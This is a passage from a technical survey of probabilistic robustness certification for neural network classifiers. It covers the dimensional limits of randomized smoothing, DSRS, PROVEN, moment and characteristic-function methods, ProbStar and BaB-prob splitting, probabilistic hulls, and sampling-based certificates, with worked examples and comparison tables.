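- Yang and colleagues allow any noise, even noise that varies with the input, but consider two classes and a certificate that uses only the vote share. They also require that for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has clearly different vote shares. If a lead that is small compared with this difference is enough for a certificate, the radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p−1/2).

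For l_∞, all three results have the same dependence on d. The radius shrinks as 1/√d at a fixed noise level, so keeping the radius fixed requires noise that grows as √d. Gaussian smoothing already achieves this rate when its l_2 radius is divided by √d, so other noise can improve on it only by a constant factor.

Kumar and colleagues' proof uses a classifier that depends only on the total brightness of an image. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the noise changes this total with a standard deviation of about 194. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 0.003 changes it by about 450, more than two standard deviations, although the l_∞ size of the attack is less than one brightness step. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, their bound limits the certified l_∞ radius to 2.3/255 for any noise of this type. The Gaussian certificate gives 0.76/255, so other noise of this type could increase the radius by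 at most a factor of about three.

The other results are less decisive for images of a particular size because of their constants. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet and a lead of γ = 0.5, Blum and colleagues' explicit bound requires an average noise level of about 0.61 per pixel. Cohen and colleagues used noise levels of 0.5 and 1 on ImageNet, so this bound alone does not rule out such a certificate.

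Blum and colleagues conclude that, as images get larger, the required noise will eventually make them unrecognizable. Cohen and colleagues had argued earlier that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. If the smaller image is still recognizable at some noise level, the larger one should be recognizable at four times that level. Since √d is also four times as large, the l_∞ radius would stay the same.

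This doesn't contradict the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at l_∞ distance 1, and the theorem assumes that some smoothed classifier tells them apart. Yang and colleagues call this a very mild assumption, but a classifier of photographs doesn't need to meet it. In practice, however, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that certified l_2 radii are similar across datasets with different image sizes.

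Some accounts extend the barrier to l_2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the certified radius shrinks as d grows. It cites a bound by Wu and others, under which the certified radius is at most 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a certain share of the noise. But for Gaussian noise with fixed σ, the radius of that ball grows like σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ at every image size. The paper's remedy is to smooth two down-sampled versions of the image.

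### Using more than the vote share

Kumar's and Yang's limits apply to certificates computed from the vote shares alone. One way to avoid these limits is to also measure how quickly p_A changes as the input moves. For the worst-case flat boundary with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, p_A initially falls at a rate of 0.053 per unit of distance. If the measured rate is lower in every direction, the base classifier cannot be the worst case, and the certified radius grows.

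*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this rate of change to derive a certified region that is symmetric around the direction of fastest change but is not a ball. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves upper limits on how much the rate of change can help. Li and colleagues describe the practical improvement as relatively marginal and say it requires many samples.

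Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing (DSRS) also measures the vote share under a second noise distribution, usually one without the longest noise vectors. If the base classifier makes errors only when the noise vector is long, the second vote is nearly unanimous, which rules out a flat decision boundary close to the input. In principle, one well-chosen second distribution is enough to find the exact radius of a two-class smoothed classifier, but choosing it requires knowing the base classifier's decision region.

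DSRS also replaces the main noise with a modified Gaussian whose vectors vary much more in length. In high dimensions, standard Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, between 193 and 195 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that if the base classifier makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors, DSRS can certify an l_2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. This converts to an l_∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as images get larger.

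This proven minimum exceeds the ordinary radius only for large images. With σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of 1.16 at p_A = 0.99, while the formula gives 3.9 for an ImageNet image and 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image. DSRS estimates both vote shares from samples, so its certificate remains valid even if the assumption about errors fails, though the radius is smaller. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 samples, DSRS consistently certified larger radii than earlier methods.

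### Certified accuracy and computing cost

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results for l_2 on 500 ImageNet test images.

| l_2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 (as listed) | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

The noise level in the third row is probably a misprint for 1. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. For σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.91. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies with the same answer, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

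Later work improved on these results by training the base classifier differently, for example on adversarial images. The 2019 result of 37 percent at radius 1 was already well above the 22.4 percent of the Lipschitz network LipNeXt. LipNeXt's certificates, however, are deterministic, and each needs only one run of the network.

For l_1 on CIFAR-10, reported certified accuracies have risen sharply:

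| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise (2019) | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% |
| Uniform noise (2020) | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% |
| Uniform noise, stability training and pre-training (2020) | 74% | 62% | 48% | 40% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, uniform noise (2026) | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a local linear approximation of the network. Certificates from sampling alone assume nothing about the network, so the 2026 figures in the last row are certificates in the same sense only if the approximation error has a proven bound.

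Smoothing is slow mainly because of sampling. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims that its method is nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) mentions another approach, adapting the number of samples to each input.

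Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, at an accuracy of 65 percent. The procedure abstains if the vote is too close, which happened for 12 percent of images with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention more likely by moving the input almost to the edge of the certified ball. Class A may then have just over half of the votes, so the smoothed classifier's answer is still correct, but the procedure cannot confirm it from a small sample and abstains.

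### The guarantee belongs to the vote

*Position* (2025) explains that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network inside it. A tiny change to an image may still fool the base network when it runs once without noise, so getting the certificate's protection requires running the vote for every prediction.

The vote can also differ from the base network's output on unaltered images. Suppose an input is a single number, and the base classifier outputs A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier outputs A only between about −0.93 and 0.93. With σ = 1.5, A gets only 49.5 percent of the votes even at 0, so the smoothed classifier never outputs A. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* cites a 2021 finding that this shrinking of decision regions makes accuracy uneven across classes.

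The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each image separately. If the procedure certifies 10,000 images, up to ten of the certificates may be false on average, and the output does not show which ones.

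## Gaussian noise as a model of the input

Gaussian noise simplifies the calculations in probabilistic verification too, where it describes outside disturbances such as camera noise.

### Linear functions of Gaussian noise

Let the random input X be Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each input value and how the values vary together. Any linear function a·X + b is then Gaussian too, with mean a·μ + b and variance aᵀΣa, so

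P(a·X + b > 0) = Φ((a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. Few distributions behave this simply. The sum of two independent uniform variables, for example, has a triangular distribution, and every further variable changes the shape again.

If the noise values are independent with standard deviation σ, the linear function has standard deviation σ‖a‖₂. For the probability of failure to be at most 0.0001, the function must be at least 3.72σ‖a‖₂ at the original input. By the dual-norm formula, a worst-case certificate over an l_2 ball of radius 3.72σ needs the same margin. The noise vector is much longer than this radius, about 28σ for an image with 784 pixels, but usually very little of it lies in the direction that lowers the function.

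### PROVEN

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, applies this formula to a linear lower bound on the margin g from a worst-case verifier such as CROWN. The margin is positive wherever the lower bound is positive, so the probability of a positive lower bound is at most the probability that the prediction stays the same. Computing the first probability takes almost no extra time.

However, the linear bound holds only inside the ball for which the verifier computed it, and Gaussian noise can move the input outside any ball. For example, the two-neuron network from the section on norm balls has margin g(x) = 1.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and linear bound propagation gives g(x) ≥ 0.25 − x₁ when both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25.

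- Applying the bound everywhere gives P(x₁ < 0.25) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.841.
- Counting only inputs inside the box gives (Φ(1) − Φ(−2)) × (Φ(2) − Φ(−2)) ≈ 0.781.
- The true probability that the margin is positive is about 0.994.

Only the second figure comes from a valid proof. The first is below the true probability by luck. With a standard deviation of 2 and the same box, applying the bound everywhere gives 0.550, which is above the true probability of 0.436.

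PROVEN caps the variance to keep 99.7 percent of the noise inside the ball, but the cap is too loose for images. In the experiments, each pixel's standard deviation is at most a third of the worst-case radius. A single Gaussian value stays within three standard deviations 99.7 percent of the time, but 784 independent values all do so only 12 percent of the time (0.9973⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.12). An l_∞ ball would need a radius of about 4.6 standard deviations to contain 99.7 percent of these noise vectors. Subtracting the probability that the noise leaves the ball makes the formula valid for any ball.

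PROVEN can also handle independent noise of other shapes. For a few inputs, it can compute the exact distribution of the weighted sum. For many inputs, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires each noise value to be symmetric and to lie between −ε and ε. If the linear bound equals m > 0 at the original input, the failure probability is at most

exp(−m²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

A failure probability of 0.0001 now requires m ≥ 4.29ε‖a‖₂. For Gaussian noise with the same variance as uniform noise on this interval, m ≥ 2.15ε‖a‖₂ would be enough. Not knowing the shape of the noise doubles the required margin in this case.

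The main results are for this bounded noise, and the Gaussian results appear only in a graph. The table compares the worst-case l_∞ radius with the radius that PROVEN certifies with a failure probability of at most 0.0001, averaged over ten images.

| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN radius | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 78.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76.1% |
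| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 33.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024, arctan | 0.0211 | 0.0280 | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 10.6% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to about 75 percent, while its introduction reports 78.9 percent for small networks and 32.8 percent for large ones. In the detailed results, the 32.8 percent maximum applies only to large networks without ReLU, and large ReLU networks gain up to 76.1 percent.

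These gains are meaningful only if the noise range grows with the certified radius, as it does in the Hoeffding formula. According to the description of the experiments, however, the noise is limited to the worst-case radius, and the worst-case certificate already covers all such noise with certainty.

Accepting a higher failure probability hardly increases the radius. On the second network in the table, lowering the guaranteed survival probability from 99.99 to 5 percent raises the radius only from 0.0556 to 0.0582. The main limit seems to be the relaxation, which gets looser as the ball grows. In the two-neuron network, the linear bound for a box of radius ε is 1.25 − 2ε − x₁. At ε = 0.625, this bound is already zero at the original input.

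### Means and variances

Another approach avoids linear bounds and computes the mean and variance of the network's output. In 2018, Bibi and others derived formulas for a network with one ReLU layer and Gaussian input. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) restates the one for the mean. If a preactivation has mean μ and standard deviation s, the mean of its ReLU output is

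μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The original variance formula required the input noise to have mean zero, a condition that Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, removed.

Both preactivations of the two-neuron network have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.354, so each ReLU output has mean 0.141. The margin has mean 0.968 and standard deviation 0.292. If it were Gaussian, it would be negative with probability 0.0005. The true failure probability is 0.0064, about 14 times higher, because ReLU sets negative preactivations to zero, which gives the margin a longer tail toward negative values.

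The mean and variance can still provide a valid certificate. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, states that any variable with this mean and variance is at or below zero with probability at most

variance/(variance + mean²) ≈ 0.083.

The prediction therefore survives with probability at least 0.917, which is better than PROVEN's valid figure of 0.781.

Deeper networks are harder to analyze because the input to the second layer is no longer Gaussian. Alfadly and colleagues approximate a deep network with one that has a single ReLU layer. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (2026) computes the exact mean and covariance of each layer's output for Gaussian input, then replaces that output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Neither approximation has a proven error bound, so the results are estimates rather than certificates.

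### Characteristic functions

*Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) instead tracks the whole distribution through the network, using characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the average of e^(itX) as a function of t. It determines the distribution and exists even for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the method does not need Gaussian input. A linear layer changes the characteristic function by a short formula, a ReLU changes it by an integral, and another integral turns the final function back into a probability.

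Pilipovsky and colleagues describe the propagation as exact, but their last step multiplies the characteristic functions of separate neurons, which is correct only if the neurons are independent. *BaB-prob* criticizes the method for assuming independence and for being too slow on deep or wide networks.

In the two-neuron network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are independent when the inputs are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. For other noise it can be wrong. Suppose each input is independently 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each equal 1 a quarter of the time, but never together. Treating them as independent gives a 1 in 16 chance that both equal 1 and the prediction changes, but the true probability is zero. If two neurons always rise together, the same assumption underestimates the failure probability, so the result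 is not a safe lower bound on the probability that the prediction stays the same either.

Pilipovsky and colleagues' example with Cauchy noise used networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. In the trials they illustrate, the computed distributions closely matched the results of sampling.

### Confidence regions

A worst-case verifier can also prove a probabilistic claim directly. If a region contains the noisy input with probability p and every input in the region is safe, the output is safe with probability at least p. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use ellipsoids as regions:

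(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ r².

If the n input values are Gaussian, r² is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives r² = n/(1 − p), which is valid for any distribution. The table shows how much larger this makes the ellipsoid, with r measured in standard deviations.

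| Inputs | Probability p | r, Gaussian | r, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 784 | 0.95 | 29 | 125 |
| 784 | 0.999 | 30 | 885 |

The two-neuron network is safe up to an l_2 distance of 0.625, or 2.5 standard deviations. Gaussian noise falls within a disc of this radius with probability 0.956. For an unknown distribution with the same mean and covariance, the probability is only guaranteed to be at least 0.68.

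This method is demanding for images even when the noise is Gaussian. With 784 pixels and p = 0.999, the network has to be robust to every change of up to 30 standard deviations, including adversarial ones. PROVEN needs a margin of only about 3.1 standard deviations in the worst direction when a linear bound holds over the whole ellipsoid.

Fazlyab and colleagues check an ellipsoid by replacing each equation y = ReLU(z) with quadratic constraints and solving a semidefinite program. They illustrate this on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of up to 50 neurons. In the tests of *BaB-prob*, their method proved none of the 24 true claims about small networks with five inputs, and it ran out of memory or time on larger networks.

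### Splitting ReLUs under random noise

In the two-neuron example, most of the gap between 0.781 and 0.994 comes from the relaxation, and splitting each ReLU into its on and off states removes that part. The ProbStar method, which Hoang-Dung Tran and others introduced in 2023, splits every ReLU that could be in either state. It describes the noisy input as c + Vα, where c is a centre, V is a matrix, and α is a Gaussian vector subject to linear inequalities. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, calls this representation a ProbStar. Each split produces two pieces, each with one more linear inequality on α. After the last layer, the verifier adds up the Gaussian probabilities of the safe pieces.

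This requires piecewise linear activations. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that applies ProbStars to networks with such activations, including some other than ReLU. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the tests below skipped pieces with very small probabilities.

BaB-prob, by Wang and Tsiotras, splits only as many ReLUs as it needs. Each case has a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the input belongs to the case and has a positive margin. The method proceeds as follows:

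1. Add up the bounds over all cases.
2. Stop if the total lower bound reaches 1 − τ, which proves the claim, or if the total upper bound is below 1 − τ, which disproves it.
3. Otherwise, take the case with the largest gap between its bounds, split one of its undecided ReLUs, and compute new linear bounds.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the input box extends to 1 in each direction, which is four standard deviations, so that almost no noise falls outside. Without splitting, the linear bound is −0.75 − x₁ and the lower bound on the probability is only 0.001. Splitting the first ReLU raises the probability bound to 0.704. Splitting the second ReLU in the case where the first is on raises it to 0.954, which is enough to prove a claim with τ = 0.05. Splitting the second ReLU in the other case too raises it to 0.994.

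Choosing which ReLU to split takes more care than in worst-case verification. The verifier has an exact formula for each first-layer preactivation in terms of the input, so it can identify which inputs belong to the on case. In deeper layers it has only bounds on the preactivation, and for some inputs these bounds do not determine the case. The lower bounds on the probability then leave these inputs out of both cases, and the upper bounds may count them twice. One version of BaB-prob avoids this problem by finishing the splits in each layer before starting the next. The other splits the ReLU with the largest estimated benefit, provided that the probability of an input with an undetermined case is at most 0.01.

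Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the proof assumes exact probabilities, which are hard to compute after splitting. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that one linear inequality holds has a simple formula, but the probability that several hold together generally does not. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated the probabilities from samples, with a confidence above 99.99 percent for nearly all results. Sampling does not require the noise to be Gaussian, so the method can in principle handle other distributions.

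The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within 120 seconds, with τ = 0.05. Settling a problem means either proving or disproving the property, so these figures are not certified accuracies. "Input splitting" is the method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which divides the input space instead of the ReLUs. The last two rows come from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for verification tools.

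| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, by layer | BaB-prob, by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 256 | 784 | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
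| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |

Splitting ReLUs works much better on networks with many inputs, while splitting the input space works better on the five-input networks. PROVEN settles fewer problems but usually takes less than a tenth of a second.

The noise in the image tests was very weak. For MNIST, a ball of radius 0.02 contained 99.7 percent of the noise. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the noise in each pixel had a standard deviation of about a sixth of one brightness step if this is an l_2 ball, or about one step if it is an l_∞ ball.

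### Probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to splitting the input space. They divide it into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, because the Gaussian probability of a box is easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, it is the product of one-dimensional probabilities. If they are correlated, a change of coordinates makes them independent. The method has five steps:

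1. Start with a box that contains almost all of the noise, for example more than 99.999 percent.
2. Choose the undecided box with the highest probability, run the network on samples from it, and favour samples whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.
3. Fit a regression tree to these samples. The tree divides the box into smaller ones by thresholds on single inputs, with the aim of separating safe from unsafe inputs.
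4. Use CROWN to label each smaller box as safe, unsafe or undecided.
5. Repeat until the undecided boxes have little probability left.

The samples only guide the splitting, so an unrepresentative sample cannot make the bounds wrong. The total probability of the safe boxes is a proven lower bound on the safety probability, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method handles any activation for which CROWN has linear bounds. CROWN needs the network's weights, so Li and colleagues' description of the method as black-box applies only to the sampling.

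The method was tested on nine collision-avoidance networks, tanh versions of these networks, and controllers for landing a rocket. The table gives the probability left undecided, which is the difference between the upper and lower bounds.

| Test | Inputs | ProbStar: undecided | ProbStar: time | Hulls: undecided | Hulls: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, ReLU | 5 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 145 to 747 s | 0.02 to 0.08 | 47 to 386 s |
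| Collision avoidance, tanh | 5 | not applicable | | 0.01 to 0.08 | 60 to 1,339 s |
| Rocket landing, ReLU | 9 | 0.36 to 0.83 | 117 to 225 s | 0.08 to 0.65 | 13 to 34 s |

The times are not directly comparable, because ProbStar ran without a graphics processor. On all nine ReLU collision networks, the hulls gave the better lower bound and ProbStar's upper bound was at least as good. Both bounds are valid, so a user could combine them. For the first network, this puts the safety probability between 0.985 and 0.997.

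In Li and colleagues' tests, a basic form of input splitting did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ReLU collision networks, although input splitting did well on such networks in the *BaB-prob* tests. Those tests only checked whether the probability reaches 0.95, whereas Li and colleagues required every undecided box to have a probability below 0.00001.

The remaining uncertainty is large for a safety application. The best lower bound on any of the ReLU collision networks is 0.985, so none of these results could support a certificate with τ = 0.01. Adding four inputs leaves much more undecided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the approach is far from being able to handle images with hundreds of pixels.

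### What a wrong noise model costs

Li and colleagues justify the Gaussian by calling it the most popular noise model in practice, but they cite no measurements. Some noise clearly has a different distribution. Rounding, which Weng and colleagues name as a source of noise, produces errors of at most half a step that are often close to uniform. In a digital camera, the number of photons that reach a pixel follows a Poisson distribution, which is close to a Gaussian in bright light but has a variance that depends on the brightness. Most colour cameras also record only one colour at each pixel and fill in the others from neighbouring pixels, which makes the noise correlated between pixels.

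Ignoring correlation can make a certificate badly wrong. Suppose the margin is a constant minus a weighted sum of the noise in 784 pixels, each with weight 1/28. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the sum also has standard deviation σ, because 784 × (1/28)² = 1. If all pixels change together, its standard deviation is 784/28 = 28 times σ. With a constant of 4σ, the failure probability depends on the correlation as follows:

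| Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 between adjacent pixels only | 1.3σ | 0.001 |
| 0.01 between all pairs | 3.0σ | 0.09 |
| Complete | 28σ | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two pixels is easy to miss, because an estimate from 1,000 recordings of the noise has a standard error of about 0.03. Measuring the variance of the weighted sum directly would reveal the problem, but the weights differ between images and rival classes, so the measurement would have to be repeated for each combination. The Gaussian formula allows for correlation, so the certificate is correct if the user supplies the right covariance matrix.

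Heavy tails are a separate problem. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 3 times in 100,000. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, does so about 3 times in 1,000. If the margin depended on a single input, a certificate based on the Gaussian would understate the failure probability by a factor of about 100.

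Averaging over many independent inputs reduces this error. By a rough calculation, the failure probability for the 784 equally weighted pixels is one or two in 10,000 with t-distributed noise, several times the Gaussian figure. Heavy tails therefore matter most for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, or for margins that depend mainly on a few pixels.

A user who trusts the covariance but not the Gaussian shape can apply Cantelli's inequality to the linear bound, as long as that bound holds for every possible noise value. To guarantee τ = 0.001, the bound's value at the original input must then be at least 31.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with 3.1 for Gaussian noise.

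## Certificates for arbitrary input distributions

Two kinds of method do not assume Gaussian noise. Sampling methods run the network on random inputs and need only a source of independent draws, such as recordings from the sensor. Analytical methods calculate probabilities, so they need a formula for the density of the inputs or for the probability that an input falls in any given box.

### Counting safe draws

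Suppose a network fails with probability greater than τ. Each independent draw is then safe with probability below 1 − τ, and N draws are all safe with probability below (1 − τ)^N. A user who issues a certificate only if all N draws are safe therefore issues a false one with probability at most δ, provided that

(1 − τ)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − τ)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/τ.

For τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this takes 13,809 draws. The number of pixels and the architecture do not affect this number, because each draw counts only as safe or unsafe.

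Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of draws, to 27,618. Ruling out rare failures takes far more draws. For τ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the test needs about 13.8 billion, which takes 16 days at 10,000 runs of the network per second.

The test also rejects many true claims. In the previous section, the two-neuron network failed with probability 0.0064 under Gaussian noise, so a claim with τ = 0.01 is true. For δ = 10⁻⁶ the test requires 1,375 draws, and the probability that all of them are safe is only about 0.00015. A user can instead allow some failures and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial confidence bound. With roughly 16,000 draws, this method has an even chance of giving a certificate.

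The user must choose N in advance and must not keep rerunning a failed test until it passes, because each attempt can raise the probability of a false certificate by as much as δ.

The Bayesian assumption behind Zakrzewski's 2004 bound reduces the number of safe draws needed by exactly one. With this assumption, the probability that the failure rate exceeds τ after N safe draws is (1 − τ)^(N+1) instead of (1 − τ)^N.

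### Scenario optimization

Anderson and Sojoudi derive their certificate from scenario optimization, a technique from control theory that replaces a condition on probabilities with conditions on samples. It has four steps:

1. Choose a family of sets in the space of network outputs, such as balls. Let p be the number of parameters that describe one set. For a ball, these are the coordinates of its centre and its radius.
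2. Draw N ≥ (2/τ)(ln(1/δ) + p) inputs and run the network on each.
3. Among the sets that contain all N outputs, find the one whose lowest safety level is highest.
4. Issue a certificate if this lowest level is nonnegative.

For a ball with centre c and radius r, the lowest safety level is a·c + b − r‖a‖_q. Worst-case verifiers apply the same dual-norm formula to inputs, but here the ball describes only outputs and does not restrict the noise.

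The guarantee requires step 3 to be a convex optimization problem. At most p of the samples then determine the solution, and the rest serve as test data. If the chosen set missed more than a share τ of the outputs, some of the test samples would probably fall outside it.

The set does not have to fit the outputs tightly. In the triangle example from the first section, the smallest disc around the outputs fails to certify a safe network because it extends below the safety limit of −0.5. A disc with centre (1, 1) and radius √2 also contains the outputs but extends down only to −0.41, so it certifies the network.

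Using half-spaces instead of balls simplifies the method further. The best lower bound is then the lowest margin among the samples, and the sample size formula applies with p = 1. For τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 25,026 samples. The simple counting argument gives the same guarantee with 11,508, so the more general theory is useful mainly when the user also wants to know where the outputs lie.

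The random input can be something other than a noisy image. In one test, a neural network controlled a system of ten connected nodes for 20 time steps, and each of the controller's connections failed with probability 0.2. Anderson and Sojoudi used 581 simulated runs to certify, with τ = 0.05, that two of the final states were safe.

### Comparison with PROVEN

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) compared this method with PROVEN, which applies probability bounds to a linear relaxation of the network. They used MNIST classifiers and uniform noise over an l_∞ ball. The table gives the largest certified radius for τ = 0.001, averaged over ten images, each with one randomly chosen rival class. The sampling results use δ = 0.00001.

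| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 |
| 2 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 |
| 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.569 |
| 4 layers of 1,024, tanh | 0.0068 | 0.0075 | 0.473 |

Some of these radii exceed 0.5. Every ball of radius 0.5 or more contains the uniform grey image, which rules out worst-case certificates, but random noise almost never produces that image.

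On the four-layer ReLU network, sampling took longer, at 535 seconds compared with 67. Much of this time went into the search for the largest radius, which draws new samples at every step. The search also weakens the guarantee slightly. Anderson and Sojoudi give its confidence as 1 − δ, but when a search tests k radii, any of the k tests could wrongly certify a radius, so the proof supports a confidence of only 1 − kδ.

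The certified radii are still conservative, because the test allows no failures. At the radii certified for τ = 0.25, the ReLU networks failed on only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of more than 48,000 new draws.

The later paper adds a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons. The table gives average lower bounds on the margin, and a positive value means a certificate on average.

| l_∞ radius | PROVEN | Sampling |
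|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48.8 | 33.3 |
| 0.0023 | 10.9 | 33.2 |
| 0.003 | −91.2 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | −8,717 | 32.6 |

PROVEN's bound weakens sharply because its linear relaxation loosens as the ball grows, while the sampled margins hardly change. On random linear classifiers, which need no relaxation, the two methods succeeded at the same radii.

The lower bound of 48.8 under symmetric noise in the first row of the CIFAR-10 table is implausibly high, since the sampled margins suggest an average margin of about 33.3 without noise. The two methods may have used different images or rival classes. Such a difference would not change the main result, because PROVEN's bounds at larger radii are far below zero.

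### Estimating very rare failures

Two methods are designed to avoid the billions of draws that very small values of τ require. In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) report failure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰ after running a network 6,000 times per image. They apply random transformations, such as rotations, and measure how much the class probabilities change instead of counting failures.

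Let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability after a random transformation. The prediction stays the same whenever Z < d. The Chernoff–Cramér inequality states that for every t > 0,

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td),

where E is the average over all transformations. CC-Cert estimates the right-hand side in three steps:

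1. Transform the image at random 200 times and compute Z each time.
2. Average e^(tZ) over these samples for 500 values of t, and keep the value that gives the lowest bound.
3. Repeat the first two steps 30 times, take the highest of the 30 bounds and divide it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

CC-Cert's weakness is that an average over samples can be far too low. Suppose one transformation in 100,000 gives Z = 1, all others give Z = 0, and d = 0.3. There is a 94% chance that none of the 6,000 samples includes the rare transformation, in which case CC-Cert reports a failure probability of practically zero instead of 0.00001.

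Pautov and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that the distribution of e^(tZ) has a long right tail and a standard deviation about equal to its mean. In the example, the standard deviation reaches 316 times the mean for large t, but the user cannot detect this from samples that miss the rare transformation. CC-Cert's guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that the user cannot check. The proof also treats t as fixed, whereas the algorithm uses the samples to choose t. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still uses CC-Cert and describes the sampled bound as a high-confidence guarantee.

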